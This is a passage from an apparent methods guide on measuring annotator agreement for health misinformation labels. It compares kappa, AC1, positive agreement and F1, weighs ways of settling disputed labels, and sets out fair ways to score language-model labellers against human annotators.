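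Defenders of kappa reply that a measure of agreement ought to depend on prevalence. Vach argued in 2005 that the dependence does not matter, and Vach and Gerke (2023) defend kappa against AC1 in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They show that Gwet's term for chance agreement equals the probability that two independent raters with the same flagging rate would disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they call counterintuitive.

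In Vach and Gerke's example, two raters each give the more common label to 90% of cases and agree on 80%. That is the lowest agreement possible at those rates, because the raters never choose the rarer label for the same case. AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11. Vach and Gerke describe pressure on researchers to switch to AC1 as an attempt at "whitewashing". They also object to using Landis and Koch's adjectives for AC1, which is usually higher than kappa, but leave open the possibility that AC1 could be useful with its own scale. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also warns against using those adjectives for AC1.

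The calculation below supports part of each side's case. Suppose two annotators each correctly label 90% of misinformation posts and 95% of other posts, and their errors are independent. Only the prevalence of misinformation changes from row to row.

| Prevalence | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Share of an annotator's flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 95% |
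| 10% | 90% | 0.56 | 0.86 | 67% |
| 2% | 90% | 0.23 | 0.89 | 27% |

Critics are right that kappa does not measure skill, since equally careful annotators can score 0.72 or 0.23 depending on how common misinformation is in the sample. A kappa from a sample enriched with misinformation is therefore a poor guide to the kappa the same annotators would get on random posts. Ranking two teams by kappa is also misleading if misinformation was much more common in one team's sample.

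But the labels get worse as prevalence falls. At 2%, nearly three-quarters of the posts an annotator flags are not misinformation, because even a small error rate across the other 98% produces many false alarms. Kappa drops accordingly, while AC1 rises to 0.89. A team that wants to find or count misinformation needs to know about this problem, so kappa's defenders have the better argument for that use. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* similarly shows that, under certain conditions, kappa indicates how much labelling errors will weaken an association estimated in later analysis.

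Attributing a low kappa to prevalence can also hide a real failure. In *Automated Detection of HONcode Website Conformity Compared to Manual Detection*, reviewers judged whether health websites met a set of quality criteria. On one criterion, they had 79.63% agreement and a Fleiss's kappa of −0.113. The paper attributes the low kappa to prevalence and concludes that kappa was not the right statistic for that criterion. However, the two figures are exactly what the formula gives if no two reviewers ever applied the rarer label to the same website. In that case, the reviewers had shown no ability to identify the rare class consistently, and the negative kappa reflected a real problem.

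### Positive and negative agreement

De Vet and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for each label. Let *a* be the number of posts both raters flag, *d* the number neither flags, and *b* and *c* the numbers that only one of them flags. Then

positive agreement = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

negative agreement = 2*d* / (2*d* + *b* + *c*)

Positive agreement estimates how likely one rater is to flag a post that the other flagged, and negative agreement estimates how likely one rater is to leave a post unflagged if the other did.

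| Share each rater flags | Percent agreement | Positive agreement | Negative agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 34% | 88% | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 10% | 88% | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| 7% | 88% | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.08 |

When only 7% of posts are misinformation, the raters nearly always agree about harmless posts, but if one flags a post, the other has only a 14% chance of flagging it too. When both raters flag equally often, kappa equals positive agreement plus negative agreement minus 1, apart from rounding. A low kappa alongside high percent agreement therefore means the raters agree poorly on one of the labels.

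Positive agreement does not correct for chance. If two raters flag posts at random and at the same rate, their expected positive agreement equals that rate. A value of 0.50 is therefore no better than chance if each rater flags half the posts, but far above chance if each flags 2%.

When one rater is a model and the other is the set of final labels, positive agreement is the same as the F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, a kind of average that stays low if either one is low. If *b* is the number of false alarms and *c* the number of missed posts, precision is *a* / (*a* + *b*) and sensitivity is *a* / (*a* + *c*). The harmonic mean is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

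F1 = 2 / ( (*a* + *b*)/*a* + (*a* + *c*)/*a* ) = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

In the illustrative table for Anik and colleagues' study, F1 is 56 / 68, or 0.82. F1 does not change if the raters swap places, so it can also describe agreement between two people. *Sleep spindle alterations in patients with Parkinson's disease* uses both F1 and kappa to measure agreement between experts marking short bursts of brain activity in sleep recordings.

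Because of this symmetry, F1 does not distinguish false alarms from missed posts. The alternative table for the same study, with 9 false alarms and 3 missed posts, also has an F1 of 0.82, although its precision is only 75%.

### How recent papers report agreement

Pessianzadeh and colleagues report both kappa and AC1 for the two experts in their cancer study. The experts first decided whether each post contained misinformation and then labelled the misinformation posts in six other ways.

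| What the experts labelled | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of misinformation | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Information type (seeking, sharing or both) | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Stance on the misinformation | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Cancer stage (prevention, treatment or other) | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Misinformation topic | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Misinformation type | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Risk level | 0.30 | 0.32 |

Misinformation type and risk level have the same kappa, but AC1 is twice as high for type. Pessianzadeh and colleagues conclude that the low kappa for type partly reflects uneven use of the labels, whereas the experts struggled to judge risk.

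Percent agreement would help to test this, but the researchers don't report it. It can be estimated from AC1. With eight labels for misinformation type, AC1's chance agreement is at most 12.5%, so an AC1 of 0.60 means the experts matched on about 60% to 65% of posts. The same reasoning for the three risk levels gives agreement of at most 55%. The experts did agree more often on type, as the researchers suggest. But they still chose different types for more than a third of the posts, and a kappa of 0.30 suggests that much of their agreement came from using the same common labels. Kappa therefore matters more than AC1 to anyone using these labels to study a rare type of misinformation.

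The gap between 0.85 and 0.90 for the presence of misinformation is more likely due to the rarely used "unclear" label, which lowers AC1's estimate of chance agreement, than to prevalence. Prevalence probably has little effect here because the final labels were split about 40% to 60%.

In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) omit kappa because it can fall sharply when one label dominates. They had two people compare 200 pairs of AI-written answers that were meant to be equivalent, and report 92% agreement, a PABAK of 0.840 and an AC1 of 0.918. Both people called 183 pairs equivalent, so they agreed on only one of the other 17. If the 16 disagreements were all between "equivalent" and some other label, kappa would be about 0.1 or lower. Zhao and colleagues mainly wanted to confirm that the pairs were equivalent, so they needed agreement on the common label.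 The same figures would be a poor basis for trusting misinformation labels, because the rare label matters most there.

Other researchers print percent agreement and kappa together, as McHugh recommends. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) asked three small language models whether answers from medical chatbots advised patients to seek lab tests or a specialist. Two pairs of models had almost identical percent agreement but different kappas:

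| Models | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Qwen | 96.22% | 0.000 |
| OLMo and Qwen | 96.24% | 0.375 |

Llama and OLMo agreed on 97.58% of answers, also with a kappa of 0.000. Liu and colleagues attribute the high percentages to how rare such advice was and conclude that the models did not agree on which answers contained it. The figures would be consistent with Llama never finding any, OLMo finding it in about 2.4% of answers and Qwen in about 3.8%, including 1.2% where both OLMo and Qwen found it. Percent agreement alone would have made Llama look equal to the other two models.

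*The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* (2026) also gives both agreement and kappa. On one item, eight raters had 97% agreement but a kappa of 0.027. The authors attribute the low kappa to skewed answers. For items on which every rating was identical, they report 100% agreement and leave kappa blank.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

All of these measures compare one set of labels with another, and both sets can be wrong. Cohen designed kappa for situations where "there is no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments" (quoted in McHugh). *Evaluating human versus machine learning performance in classifying research abstracts* also treats agreement among classifiers as separate from whether their labels match the truth.

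High agreement is good evidence of accuracy only if the raters make their mistakes independently. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* warns that they may not, and fact-checkers have many chances to make the same mistake. Suppose a sample of 100 posts contains 34 with misinformation, and 8 of those repeat a false claim about vaccines and autism. If two annotators both rely on the CDC's rewritten page, they might label all 8 as free of misinformation and every other post correctly. Percent agreement would be 100%, and kappa, PABAK, AC1 and positive agreement would all be 1, even though both missed almost a quarter of the misinformation.

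## Turning disagreements into final labels

Most ways of scoring a model require one label per post, so the team has to settle the posts on which its annotators disagree. Before resolving these disagreements, it should save each annotator's independent labels and compute percent agreement and kappa from them. Agreement measured after discussion is uninformative because annotators who have resolved every disagreement agree on every post.

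The team should also choose its method for resolving disagreements before it sees the model's scores, because the common methods can give the same model quite different results.

### How much the method can matter

The three annotators in Anik and colleagues' validation sample were unanimous on 82 posts and split two to one on the other 19. The three pairs of annotators disagreed on 12, 11 and 15 posts, which is enough to work out how often each annotator disagreed with the other two. If those numbers are A, B and C, then A + B = 12, A + C = 11 and B + C = 15. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives 2A = 8, so A is 4, B is 8 and C is 7.

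The annotators settled the final labels for these 19 posts through discussion and more fact-checking. The model's labels differed from the final labels on 12 posts, fewer than the 19 decided by discussion, so its score depends heavily on how those discussions went.

Suppose 5 of the model's 12 mistakes were on unanimous posts. It then matched 77 of the 82 unanimous labels and the final labels on 12 of the 19 disputed posts, which gives the published agreement of 88.1%. Its agreement would have been 76% (77 of 101) if the annotators had settled every dispute against it, 95% (96 of 101) if they had settled every dispute in its favour, and 94% (77 of 82) if they had dropped the disputed posts.

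Anik and colleagues do not report how many of the mistakes were on disputed posts, so the table repeats the calculation for the lowest and highest possible numbers, assuming that unanimous labels were not changed.

| Model's mistakes on unanimous posts | All disputes settled against the model | All settled in its favour | Disputed posts dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 76% | 95% | 94% |
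| 12 | 69% | 88% | 85% |

A careful team would not land on either extreme, but even a few disputes settled differently would move the score by several points.

### Voting or talking it over

A majority vote takes no extra time, anyone can repeat it from the saved labels, and no single annotator can dominate it. With three annotators and two labels, one label always wins, but adding an "unclear" option makes a three-way tie possible.

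Majority voting is least reliable on the posts where annotators disagree. Suppose three annotators are each right on 90% of posts and make their mistakes independently. The majority will be right on 97% of posts, but on most of those all three annotators agree. They will split on 27% of posts, with the majority right on 24.3% of all posts and wrong on 2.7%. On a disputed post the majority is therefore right 90% of the time, the same as a single annotator, because the dissenter's vote cancels one of the other two. Disputed posts also tend to be harder than average, so the true figure is probably lower. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) adds that voting does badly when most annotators are inaccurate, or when some are much better than others.

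Discussion can help because one annotator may have noticed something that the others missed. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) compared discussion with voting in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*. Three retina specialists separately graded photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, then discussed every image on which they differed until they agreed. They finally judged 210 images to show moderate or worse disease. A majority vote on their original grades would have missed 25 of these, and would have recorded no disease at all in 22 of the 25.

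Discussion changed the grade of 113 of the 1,813 images, and 97 of those changes were towards more severe disease. Krause and colleagues treated the specialists' consensus as the truth, so the changes don't prove that the new grades were right, but the mistakes they describe make it plausible. Dust on a lens can look like a damaged blood vessel, and a tiny lesion is easy to overlook until somebody points to it. Similarly, a fact-checker who has found a decisive source can show it to colleagues who missed it.

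The choice of method also changed how good the models looked. Krause and colleagues scored them by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a diseased image above a healthy one. An earlier model scored 0.978 against the majority vote and 0.960 against the consensus. The final model scored 0.986 against both, so its improvement was about three times as large against the consensus.

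Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, tested whether discussion made workers' answers more accurate. They recruited 316 online workers for the discussion condition, in which some tasks asked whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. They put workers in groups with one dissenter, had them exchange reasons in a text chat, and then asked each for a final answer in private. On 25 sentences with known answers, workers became more accurate after discussion. A comparison group that saw only how others had voted did not detectably improve, and neither did a group that looked at the sentences again. This suggests that the arguments helped and that seeing others' votes was not enough.

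However, the two comparison groups had only 26 and 24 people, so the study could have missed a small improvement. Schaekermann and colleagues also left out answers that workers had changed to "irresolvable", which may have removed some of the hardest cases. They scored workers individually, so the experiment does not show how discussion compares with a majority vote of the same people.

Together, the two studies support discussion when a dispute depends on something one person can show another. Discussion works less well when the label is vague. In the 2018 experiment, groups were less likely to reach agreement if they attributed their disagreement to a vague definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste.

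Discussion can also push a group towards blunter labels than some of its members chose alone. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), annotators judged whether sentences were hostile to autistic people. Working alone, half of them labelled certain sentences "ableist but not anti-autistic". As a group, they stopped using the middle of the scale. They called the same sentences "explicitly anti-autistic" and used "unrelated" for sentences they were unsure about calling harmless. A group discussing a half-true health post might likewise settle on whichever label feels safer to defend.

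Some teams combine majority voting with discussion. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), researchers calculated a majority vote for each recording. Each annotator then reviewed the votes alone and flagged any they disagreed with. The group discussed only the flagged recordings and those on which every annotator had chosen a different label. This saves time and still gives a lone dissenter who feels strongly a chance to explain. A dissenter who made a mistake can accept the vote without a meeting.

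Annotators sometimes discover during discussion that they have been following different rules. Krause and colleagues found that some of their specialists had been counting deposits within two disc diameters of the centre of the retina, when the protocol specified one. The specialists then reassessed every image the mistake could have affected, including those on which they had agreed. A health team that discovers a similar misunderstanding, for example over whether questions count as misinformation, needs to recheck every post it could have affected, because correcting only the disputed posts would leave final labels based on two different rules.

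### Asking another person or looking for more evidence

In adjudication, an additional person decides the disputed labels. This makes good use of an expensive expert, who reads only the posts that others disagreed on. Judging by the agreement figures that Pessianzadeh and colleagues published, the oncologist in the cancer study decided about 30 of the 400 posts.

The drawback is that one person decides all the hardest cases. Thirty posts can change a model's agreement rate by as much as seven or eight percentage points. An oncologist who is strict about preliminary evidence would produce different final labels from a lenient one, and readers could not tell which kind of oncologist had decided.

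Teams can limit this by using an adjudicator only for disagreements that remain after the raters have regraded or discussed the items. In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), two specialists graded each image independently. If they still disagreed after each had graded it three times, a separate senior specialist decided. In *Ask or Answer*, by Song, Anik and colleagues (2026), three doctoral students rated simulated conversations about health misinformation. The students discussed their larger disagreements first, and an expert in health informatics then decided what remained.

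An adjudicator who receives only disputed posts knows that each one is difficult. Mixing in some posts the annotators agreed on hides which ones are disputed and tests whether the adjudicator applies the codebook as the annotators did. The adjudicator should see the annotators' reasons and sources, but not their names.

Checking the facts again is often better than asking for another opinion, because it can produce evidence that nobody had the first time. Fact-checking sites such as Snopes, which Anik and colleagues consulted in their earlier labelling rounds, help with well-known claims. They are less useful for an obscure remedy that no professional has examined, and they cannot settle whether a post is a joke.

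It therefore helps to ask why the annotators differed before choosing a remedy. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) separates ambiguous cases, which need more context, from cases on which people disagree, which need discussion. Similarly, Schaekermann and colleagues found that when groups resolved a dispute, their answer was more likely to be correct if members had blamed missing context, and less likely if they thought the case needed expertise. Those findings are based on only a few sentences, but they fit common sense. Three information scientists who are unsure about a drug dose won't find the right dose by discussing it, and should ask a pharmacist.

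### Weighting annotators by their estimated reliability

A vote counts every annotator equally, even a careless one. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a way to estimate each annotator's error rates without knowing the right answers. They developed it for patient records, where different doctors may record different answers from the same patient.

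*DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips labelled for boredom and other states, sets out the procedure. Applied to health posts, it works as follows:

1. Guess each post's correct label from the annotators' answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and calculate each annotator's error rates, separately for misinformation and other posts.
3. Estimate each post's label again, giving more weight to annotators with lower error rates.
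4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing or the procedure reaches a set number of rounds.

The result is a probability for each post as well as a label. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example that shows how it can overrule a vote. Their two categories have no names, so call the first one misinformation and suppose that it makes up 20% of posts. Three annotators behave like this:

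| Annotator | Flags misinformation | Flags other posts | Label for this post |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% of the time | 40% of the time | Misinformation |
| Second | 65% of the time | 30% of the time | Misinformation |
| Third | 90% of the time | 20% of the time | Not |

Each label's prevalence is multiplied by the probability of each annotator's answer given that label. For "misinformation" this gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975, and for "not" it gives 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability of misinformation is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, although two of the three annotators chose it. The third annotator's "not" outweighs the two flags because the third rarely misses misinformation, while the first two often flag harmless posts.

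Passonneau and Carpenter used the method to label the meanings of words in sentences, with up to 25 online workers labelling each sentence. The method gave most sentences a label with high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. This cost less than half as much as the conventional approach.

However, the method cannot check labels against the facts. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* calls it a "popularity contest for labels", because it rates annotators by how well they match their peers. If two annotators share a misconception about vaccines and a third knows better, the method may rate the third as unreliable. It assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent given the true label, which is false when they consult the same outdated web page.

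Dawid and Skene's method can also fail when annotators are good at different things. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares it with voting in two situations. When most workers answer carelessly, voting does poorly and the method finds the few experts. When there are two types of item and some workers are expert in only one, the method can give those workers' answers heavy weight on both types, and voting does better. A health sample that mixes posts about HIV and influenza could have the second problem.

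A typical validation study has too few annotators for this method. Three annotators choosing between two labels can produce eight patterns of answers. The shares of these patterns add up to 100%, so only seven are independent. The method also has seven unknowns: the prevalence of misinformation, and a sensitivity and specificity for each annotator. With as many unknowns as independent shares, a good fit is no evidence that the annotators' mistakes were independent. With only two annotators, there are five unknowns and three independent shares, so the team can't estimate the error rates without outside information.

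In the running example, the three annotators dissented on 4, 8 and 7 posts. Their records are similar enough that one annotator's label would probably never outweigh the other two, so the method would return the same labels as a majority vote. The method is more useful for large crowdsourced datasets in which many workers each label some of the posts.

### Dropping disputed posts or keeping the split

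A team can also drop disputed posts instead of settling them. This leaves only labels that everybody accepts, which may be reasonable for choosing clear examples to put in a codebook or a prompt. It is a poor choice for scoring a model, because the rest of the collection will include difficult posts, and a test without them will usually make the model look better than it is. In the table above, if the model made 5 mistakes on unanimous posts, dropping the 19 disputed posts raises its score from 88% to 94%.

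The effect can be larger when models replace the annotators. Pessianzadeh and colleagues ran two models on their full collection and kept the 1,730 posts that both called misinformation. They excluded from their main comparisons the 3,153 posts on which the models disagreed. This left them with relatively confident cases, but they excluded nearly twice as many posts as they kept.

The team can use a separate label for disputes it could not settle. The annotators in the speech study used "No consensus" when they could not agree, and "Cannot say" when they all agreed that the recording didn't contain enough information. Posts with either label lack a usable answer, so the paper should report how many there were and give the model's score with and without them.

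A graded label records how annotators split as a number. The simplest version is the share of annotators who chose each label, which *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) calls "naive soft" labelling. A post that two of three annotators call misinformation gets 0.67. A model can then receive two-thirds of a point for flagging the post, or one-third for not flagging it.

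This makes the score less sensitive to how disputes are resolved. With 5 mistakes on unanimous posts, the model in the running example would score between 83% and 89%, compared with 76% to 95% when each disputed post gets a single label. However, no model could score 100%, and three annotators give only a rough measure of uncertainty. A value of 0.67 could mean that the post is ambiguous or that one tired annotator made a mistake.

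### How resolution can favour the wrong label

The most senior or confident person may prevail regardless of the evidence. A doctoral student may find it hard to tell a supervisor that a source doesn't support the supervisor's label. Schaekermann and colleagues reduced this risk by giving workers invented names, using text instead of speech, and collecting final answers privately. In groups that were initially split two to one, they found no significant difference between how often the group ended with the original majority's answer and how often it did not.

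They also found, to their surprise, that groups in which everyone wrote roughly the same amount were less likely to resolve a case correctly, perhaps because the person who knew the answer had more to explain. Those workers were strangers with no rank, so the result is weak evidence about a research team that includes a professor. Having each annotator write down a reason and a source before the meeting makes it easier to judge the argument instead of the person.

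The model's label can also influence the discussion, even if the team hid it during the first round of labelling. In a two-to-one dispute, it acts as a fourth vote. In the earlier example, the annotators settled 7 disputes against the model. If seeing its label had changed their minds on 4 of those, the model's agreement would have risen from 88% to 92%. Kappa between the annotators would have stayed the same, because the team had already computed it, so readers would see no sign of the problem.

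A team may review only the posts on which the model and the people differ, since these contain all the apparent mistakes. This creates a subtler bias, because the review can raise the model's agreement but never lower it. With two labels, every correction to the human label turns a mismatch into a match. Suppose a model differs from the majority vote on 15 of 101 posts, and reviewers decide that it was right about 5 of them. Its agreement rises from 85% to 90%. The reviewers never look at the other 86 posts, where the model and the people may have made the same mistake and correcting it would lower the score.

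The 2018 eye study avoided this by also checking images on which the algorithm and the human grader agreed. Specialists reviewed every disagreement in which at least one of the two had graded the disease as moderate or worse. They also reviewed random samples of 75 images that both had graded as moderate or worse and 1,175 that both had graded as milder. A health team can do the same and weight the sampled agreements to represent all agreements. If it has only a hundred posts, it can review them all.

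A later check of Anik and colleagues' dataset appears to have been one-sided in a different way, because it covered only posts already identified as misinformation and could not find any that the classifier had missed. Song and colleagues describe a final filter in which GPT-5-mini and people using web searches reviewed these posts. Apparently 769 of the 1,161 remained. If all 392 removed posts came from the 831 that the classifier had added, only 53% of its additions survived. Some posts may have been removed for other reasons, such as being unclear, but the filter suggests that many of the original labels were doubtful.

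Song and colleagues support the filtered dataset with a validation on 100 posts, in which three annotators had a mean pairwise agreement of 87.4% and kappas of at least 0.67. Those figures come from the 2025 validation, where the pairwise agreement rates of 88.1%, 89.1% and 85.1% average 87.4%. That validation came before the filter and measured agreement among the annotators, so it is not evidence that the filter worked. Recording the date and purpose of each set of labels makes this kind of mix-up less likely.

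### The case for keeping disagreement

Some researchers object to settling every disagreement, because disagreements can be informative. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) cites a study of tweets about gangs, in which annotators from the communities concerned interpreted posts differently from graduate students. A majority vote would discard the community annotators' knowledge whenever the students outnumbered them. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) similarly argues that whoever decides whether to filter a hateful post should know if the people it targets disagree with the majority.

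These examples concern offence and meaning, on which people can reasonably differ. Whether ivermectin shrinks a prostate is a factual question, and an annotator who gets it wrong has made an error. But disputes over health posts are often about what the author meant. If one of three careful readers takes a joke about vaccines seriously, other readers probably will too, and a single label of "not misinformation" hides this. Pessianzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that adjudication "collapses some underlying uncertainty into a single label", and they plan to model disagreement directly in future work.

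A moderator eventually has to remove a post or leave it up, and a system like Anik and colleagues' has to reply or stay silent. That decision can still take into account how the reviewers split. For example, a platform could remove a post only if all three reviewers call it misinformation, and attach a warning if two of three do. The right cut-off depends on the harm each kind of mistake would cause.

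Some disagreements also make no difference to the decision. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two annotators check AI-written narratives, and both labelled 60 of them. Their kappa was 0.15 with four categories but 1 when the question was whether the content was problematic, because every dispute was about whether a narrative was true or unverifiable. The kappa of 1 probably rests on very few problematic narratives, since there were only 8 among the 150 in the whole audit. Nobody needs to settle these disputes if unverifiable content is acceptable, but the final label would depend on how they were settled under Anik and colleagues' codebook, which counts unverified claims as misinformation.

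For most validation studies, the safest course is to give each post a final label for scoring and publish the original labels beside it, along with how the team settled each disagreement. Other researchers can then rescore the model using a majority vote or a graded label and see whether its score depends on how disagreements are settled.

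## Scoring the model against the final labels and against individual annotators

Once every post has a final label, the team can score the model. Two models with almost the same kappa can make quite different mistakes, yet many papers summarise the result in a single kappa.

In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Jamie, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) measured how much breast cancer misinformation TikTok's search returns. They used GPT-5.4-nano to label one screenshot from each of 9,020 search results. They checked it and two other models on 50 results that people had labelled, 19 as misinformation and 31 as not. They give full counts for GPT-5.4-nano, and the other two models' counts can be calculated from the published rates.

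| Model | Misinformation found, of 19 | False alarms, of 31 | Accuracy | Kappa | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 16 (84%) | 3 | 88% | 0.75 | 62% to 94% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13 (68%) | 0 | 88% | 0.73 | 46% to 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 (63%) | 1 | 84% | 0.64 | 41% to 81% |

Nano and Mini each labelled 44 of the 50 results correctly. Nano missed three cases of misinformation and wrongly flagged three other results, so it flagged 19 in total, as did the human fact-checkers. All six of Mini's mistakes were missed misinformation. It flagged 13 results, so prevalence estimated from its labels would be 26% instead of 38%. Someone collecting clear examples of misinformation might still prefer Mini, because it raised no false alarms.

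The sample can't show which model finds more misinformation. Nano found three more misinformation results than Mini, but if those were the only three on which they differed, all three would go to the same model by chance one time in four.

Jamie and colleagues acknowledge that 50 results are too few to estimate error rates for each kind of search. Nano wrongly flagged 3 of 31 results, or 10%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 25%. But it flagged only 6% to 7% of the cancer-related results from medical searches, and 3% to 4% of those from searches for other patients' stories, so its false alarm rate in those searches cannot be as high as 10%. Even a 3% rate would account for nearly half of the flags from medical searches and most of those from searches for stories. Their main finding is safer, because errors of this size could not produce the gap between these searches and searches for alternative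 medicine, which returned flagged results about 54% of the time. They do not say who labelled the 50 results.

### Why the usual comparison is unfair

Papers often compare the kappa between human annotators with the kappa between the model and the final labels. Similar values don't show that the model is as good as a person, though readers may draw that conclusion. The first kappa compares two individuals, who both make mistakes, while the second compares the model with labels that several people have voted on or discussed.

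Suppose three annotators and a model each label 90% of posts correctly, with independent errors, and half the posts are misinformation. The final label is the annotators' majority vote, which is right 97% of the time.

| Comparison | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators with each other | 82% | 0.64 |
| The model with the final labels | 88% | 0.76 |
| One annotator with the final labels | 91% | 0.82 |

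The model and the three annotators are equally accurate, but the model seems better if the reader compares its kappa against the final labels (0.76) with the kappa between two annotators (0.64). A model that was right on only 84% of posts would also reach 0.64 against the final labels, despite making 60% more mistakes than an annotator. Scoring the annotators against the final labels favours them instead, 0.82 to 0.76, because each of them voted on those labels and the model did not.

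In *Characterizing Cancer Symptom Experiences and Related Psychosocial Concerns Through Chinese Social Media*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to find posts in which cancer patients describe their own experience. This is a health-labelling task, but it doesn't check for misinformation. Two research assistants with backgrounds in oncology nursing labelled 400 posts without seeing the model's labels or each other's. They agreed on 357 posts (89%), with a kappa of 0.78, and a third researcher settled the other 43. The model matched the final labels on 329 posts (82%), with a kappa of 0.65.

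On average, the assistants matched the final labels more often than they matched each other. There were only two possible labels, so the third researcher had to side with one of the assistants on each of the 43 disputed posts. This raised their average match with the final labels to 378.5 of the 400 posts, or 95%. Comparing that with the model's 82% would exaggerate the gap between the model and the assistants.

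The model's average agreement with a single assistant is the fairer figure. On every post where the assistants disagreed, the model must have matched exactly one of them. The average therefore depends only on how many of the model's 71 mistakes were on posts where the assistants agreed, and it must lie between 77% and 88%. The assistants agreed with each other on 89% of posts, so even in the best case the model agreed with an assistant slightly less often than the other assistant did.

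Yu and colleagues report a sensitivity of 86% on a sample with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged posts, although the model had flagged only 26,086 of the 338,913 posts overall. Of the 200 unflagged posts in the sample, 24 should have been flagged. If those 200 were drawn at random from all unflagged posts, weighting the sample to match the full set would lower the sensitivity to about 35%.

For another task, labelling six symptoms in 300 posts, Yu and colleagues did score the model against each assistant separately, and the average kappas were 0.71 and 0.75. For physical impairment, the kappas were only 0.56 and 0.62. Because they don't report the assistants' kappa with each other, readers can't tell whether the model did poorly or the symptom was hard for anyone to judge.

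In *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (Li, Karampatakis and colleagues, 2025), five experts labelled the sentiment of 400 posts from two online communities for people with lung conditions. In the asthma community, kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.49 to 0.71, while each expert's kappa with the majority label was between 0.70 and 0.79. The difference shows how much experts' kappas rise when their own labels help determine the standard. Across both communities, the GPT models' kappas with individual experts ranged from 0.42 to 0.75.

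Li and colleagues also added each model to the panel as a sixth annotator. Overall kappa for the asthma posts rose from 0.586 to between 0.598 and 0.614. The panel went from 10 pairs of annotators to 15, so the model's kappa with the experts must have averaged roughly 0.62 to 0.67 to raise the average that much. Adding VADER, an older word-counting method, lowered the overall kappa to 0.41.

Researchers in one study found no statistically significant difference in agreement between the human pairs and the pairs that included a model, and concluded that the models had reached expert-level agreement. The result only weakly supports that conclusion, because a small study can easily miss a real difference, and the ten human pairs came from only five people.

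In the running example, the model agrees with the final labels on about 88% of posts, and the annotators agree with one another at about the same rate. If the annotators' errors were independent, agreement of 87.5% would mean that each was right on about 93% of posts. If the final labels were also always correct, the model would be right on about 88% and would make over 50% more mistakes than an annotator. The published figures don't allow a direct comparison, because the model's average agreement with a single annotator could be anywhere from 76% to 94%.

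### The alternative annotator test

A fair comparison scores the model and an annotator against the same people, none of whom is the annotator in question. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, built a formal test on this idea. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 randomly chosen posts. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each post, find the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the person left out.
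2. Calculate how often the model's share was at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's was at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both. Calderon and colleagues call these two figures advantage probabilities.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's figure, because the model's labels are cheaper. They suggest 0.20 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as students, and 0.10 for crowd workers.
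4. Use a t-test to check whether the model's figure exceeds the person's reduced figure by more than chance would explain.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, using stricter cut-offs for the p-values, since each extra test gives the model another opportunity to pass by luck. The recommended correction is the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure.
6. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of annotators for whom the model passed. The model passes overall if this is at least 50%.

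With three annotators and two labels, the model and the annotator left out tie on most posts. The annotator left out does better only when all three annotators agree and the model differs. The model does better only when it matches the other two annotators and the one left out does not.

In the running example, suppose again that the model made 5 of its 12 mistakes on unanimous posts and the other 7 on the 19 disputed posts. If the discussions always confirmed the majority, the model agreed with the majority on the remaining 12 disputed posts. The split of those 12 posts among the annotators is invented.

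| Annotator left out | Annotator did better | Model did better | Model at least as good | Annotator at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 posts | 3 posts | 95% | 97% |
| Second | 5 posts | 5 posts | 95% | 95% |
| Third | 5 posts | 4 posts | 95% | 96% |

These annotators had backgrounds in information science, so 0.15 is a reasonable allowance. It reduces their figures to between 80% and 82%, far below the model's 95%. All three p-values are below 0.0001, and the corrected cut-offs for three tests run from 0.009 to 0.027, so the model passes against every annotator and its winning rate is 100%.

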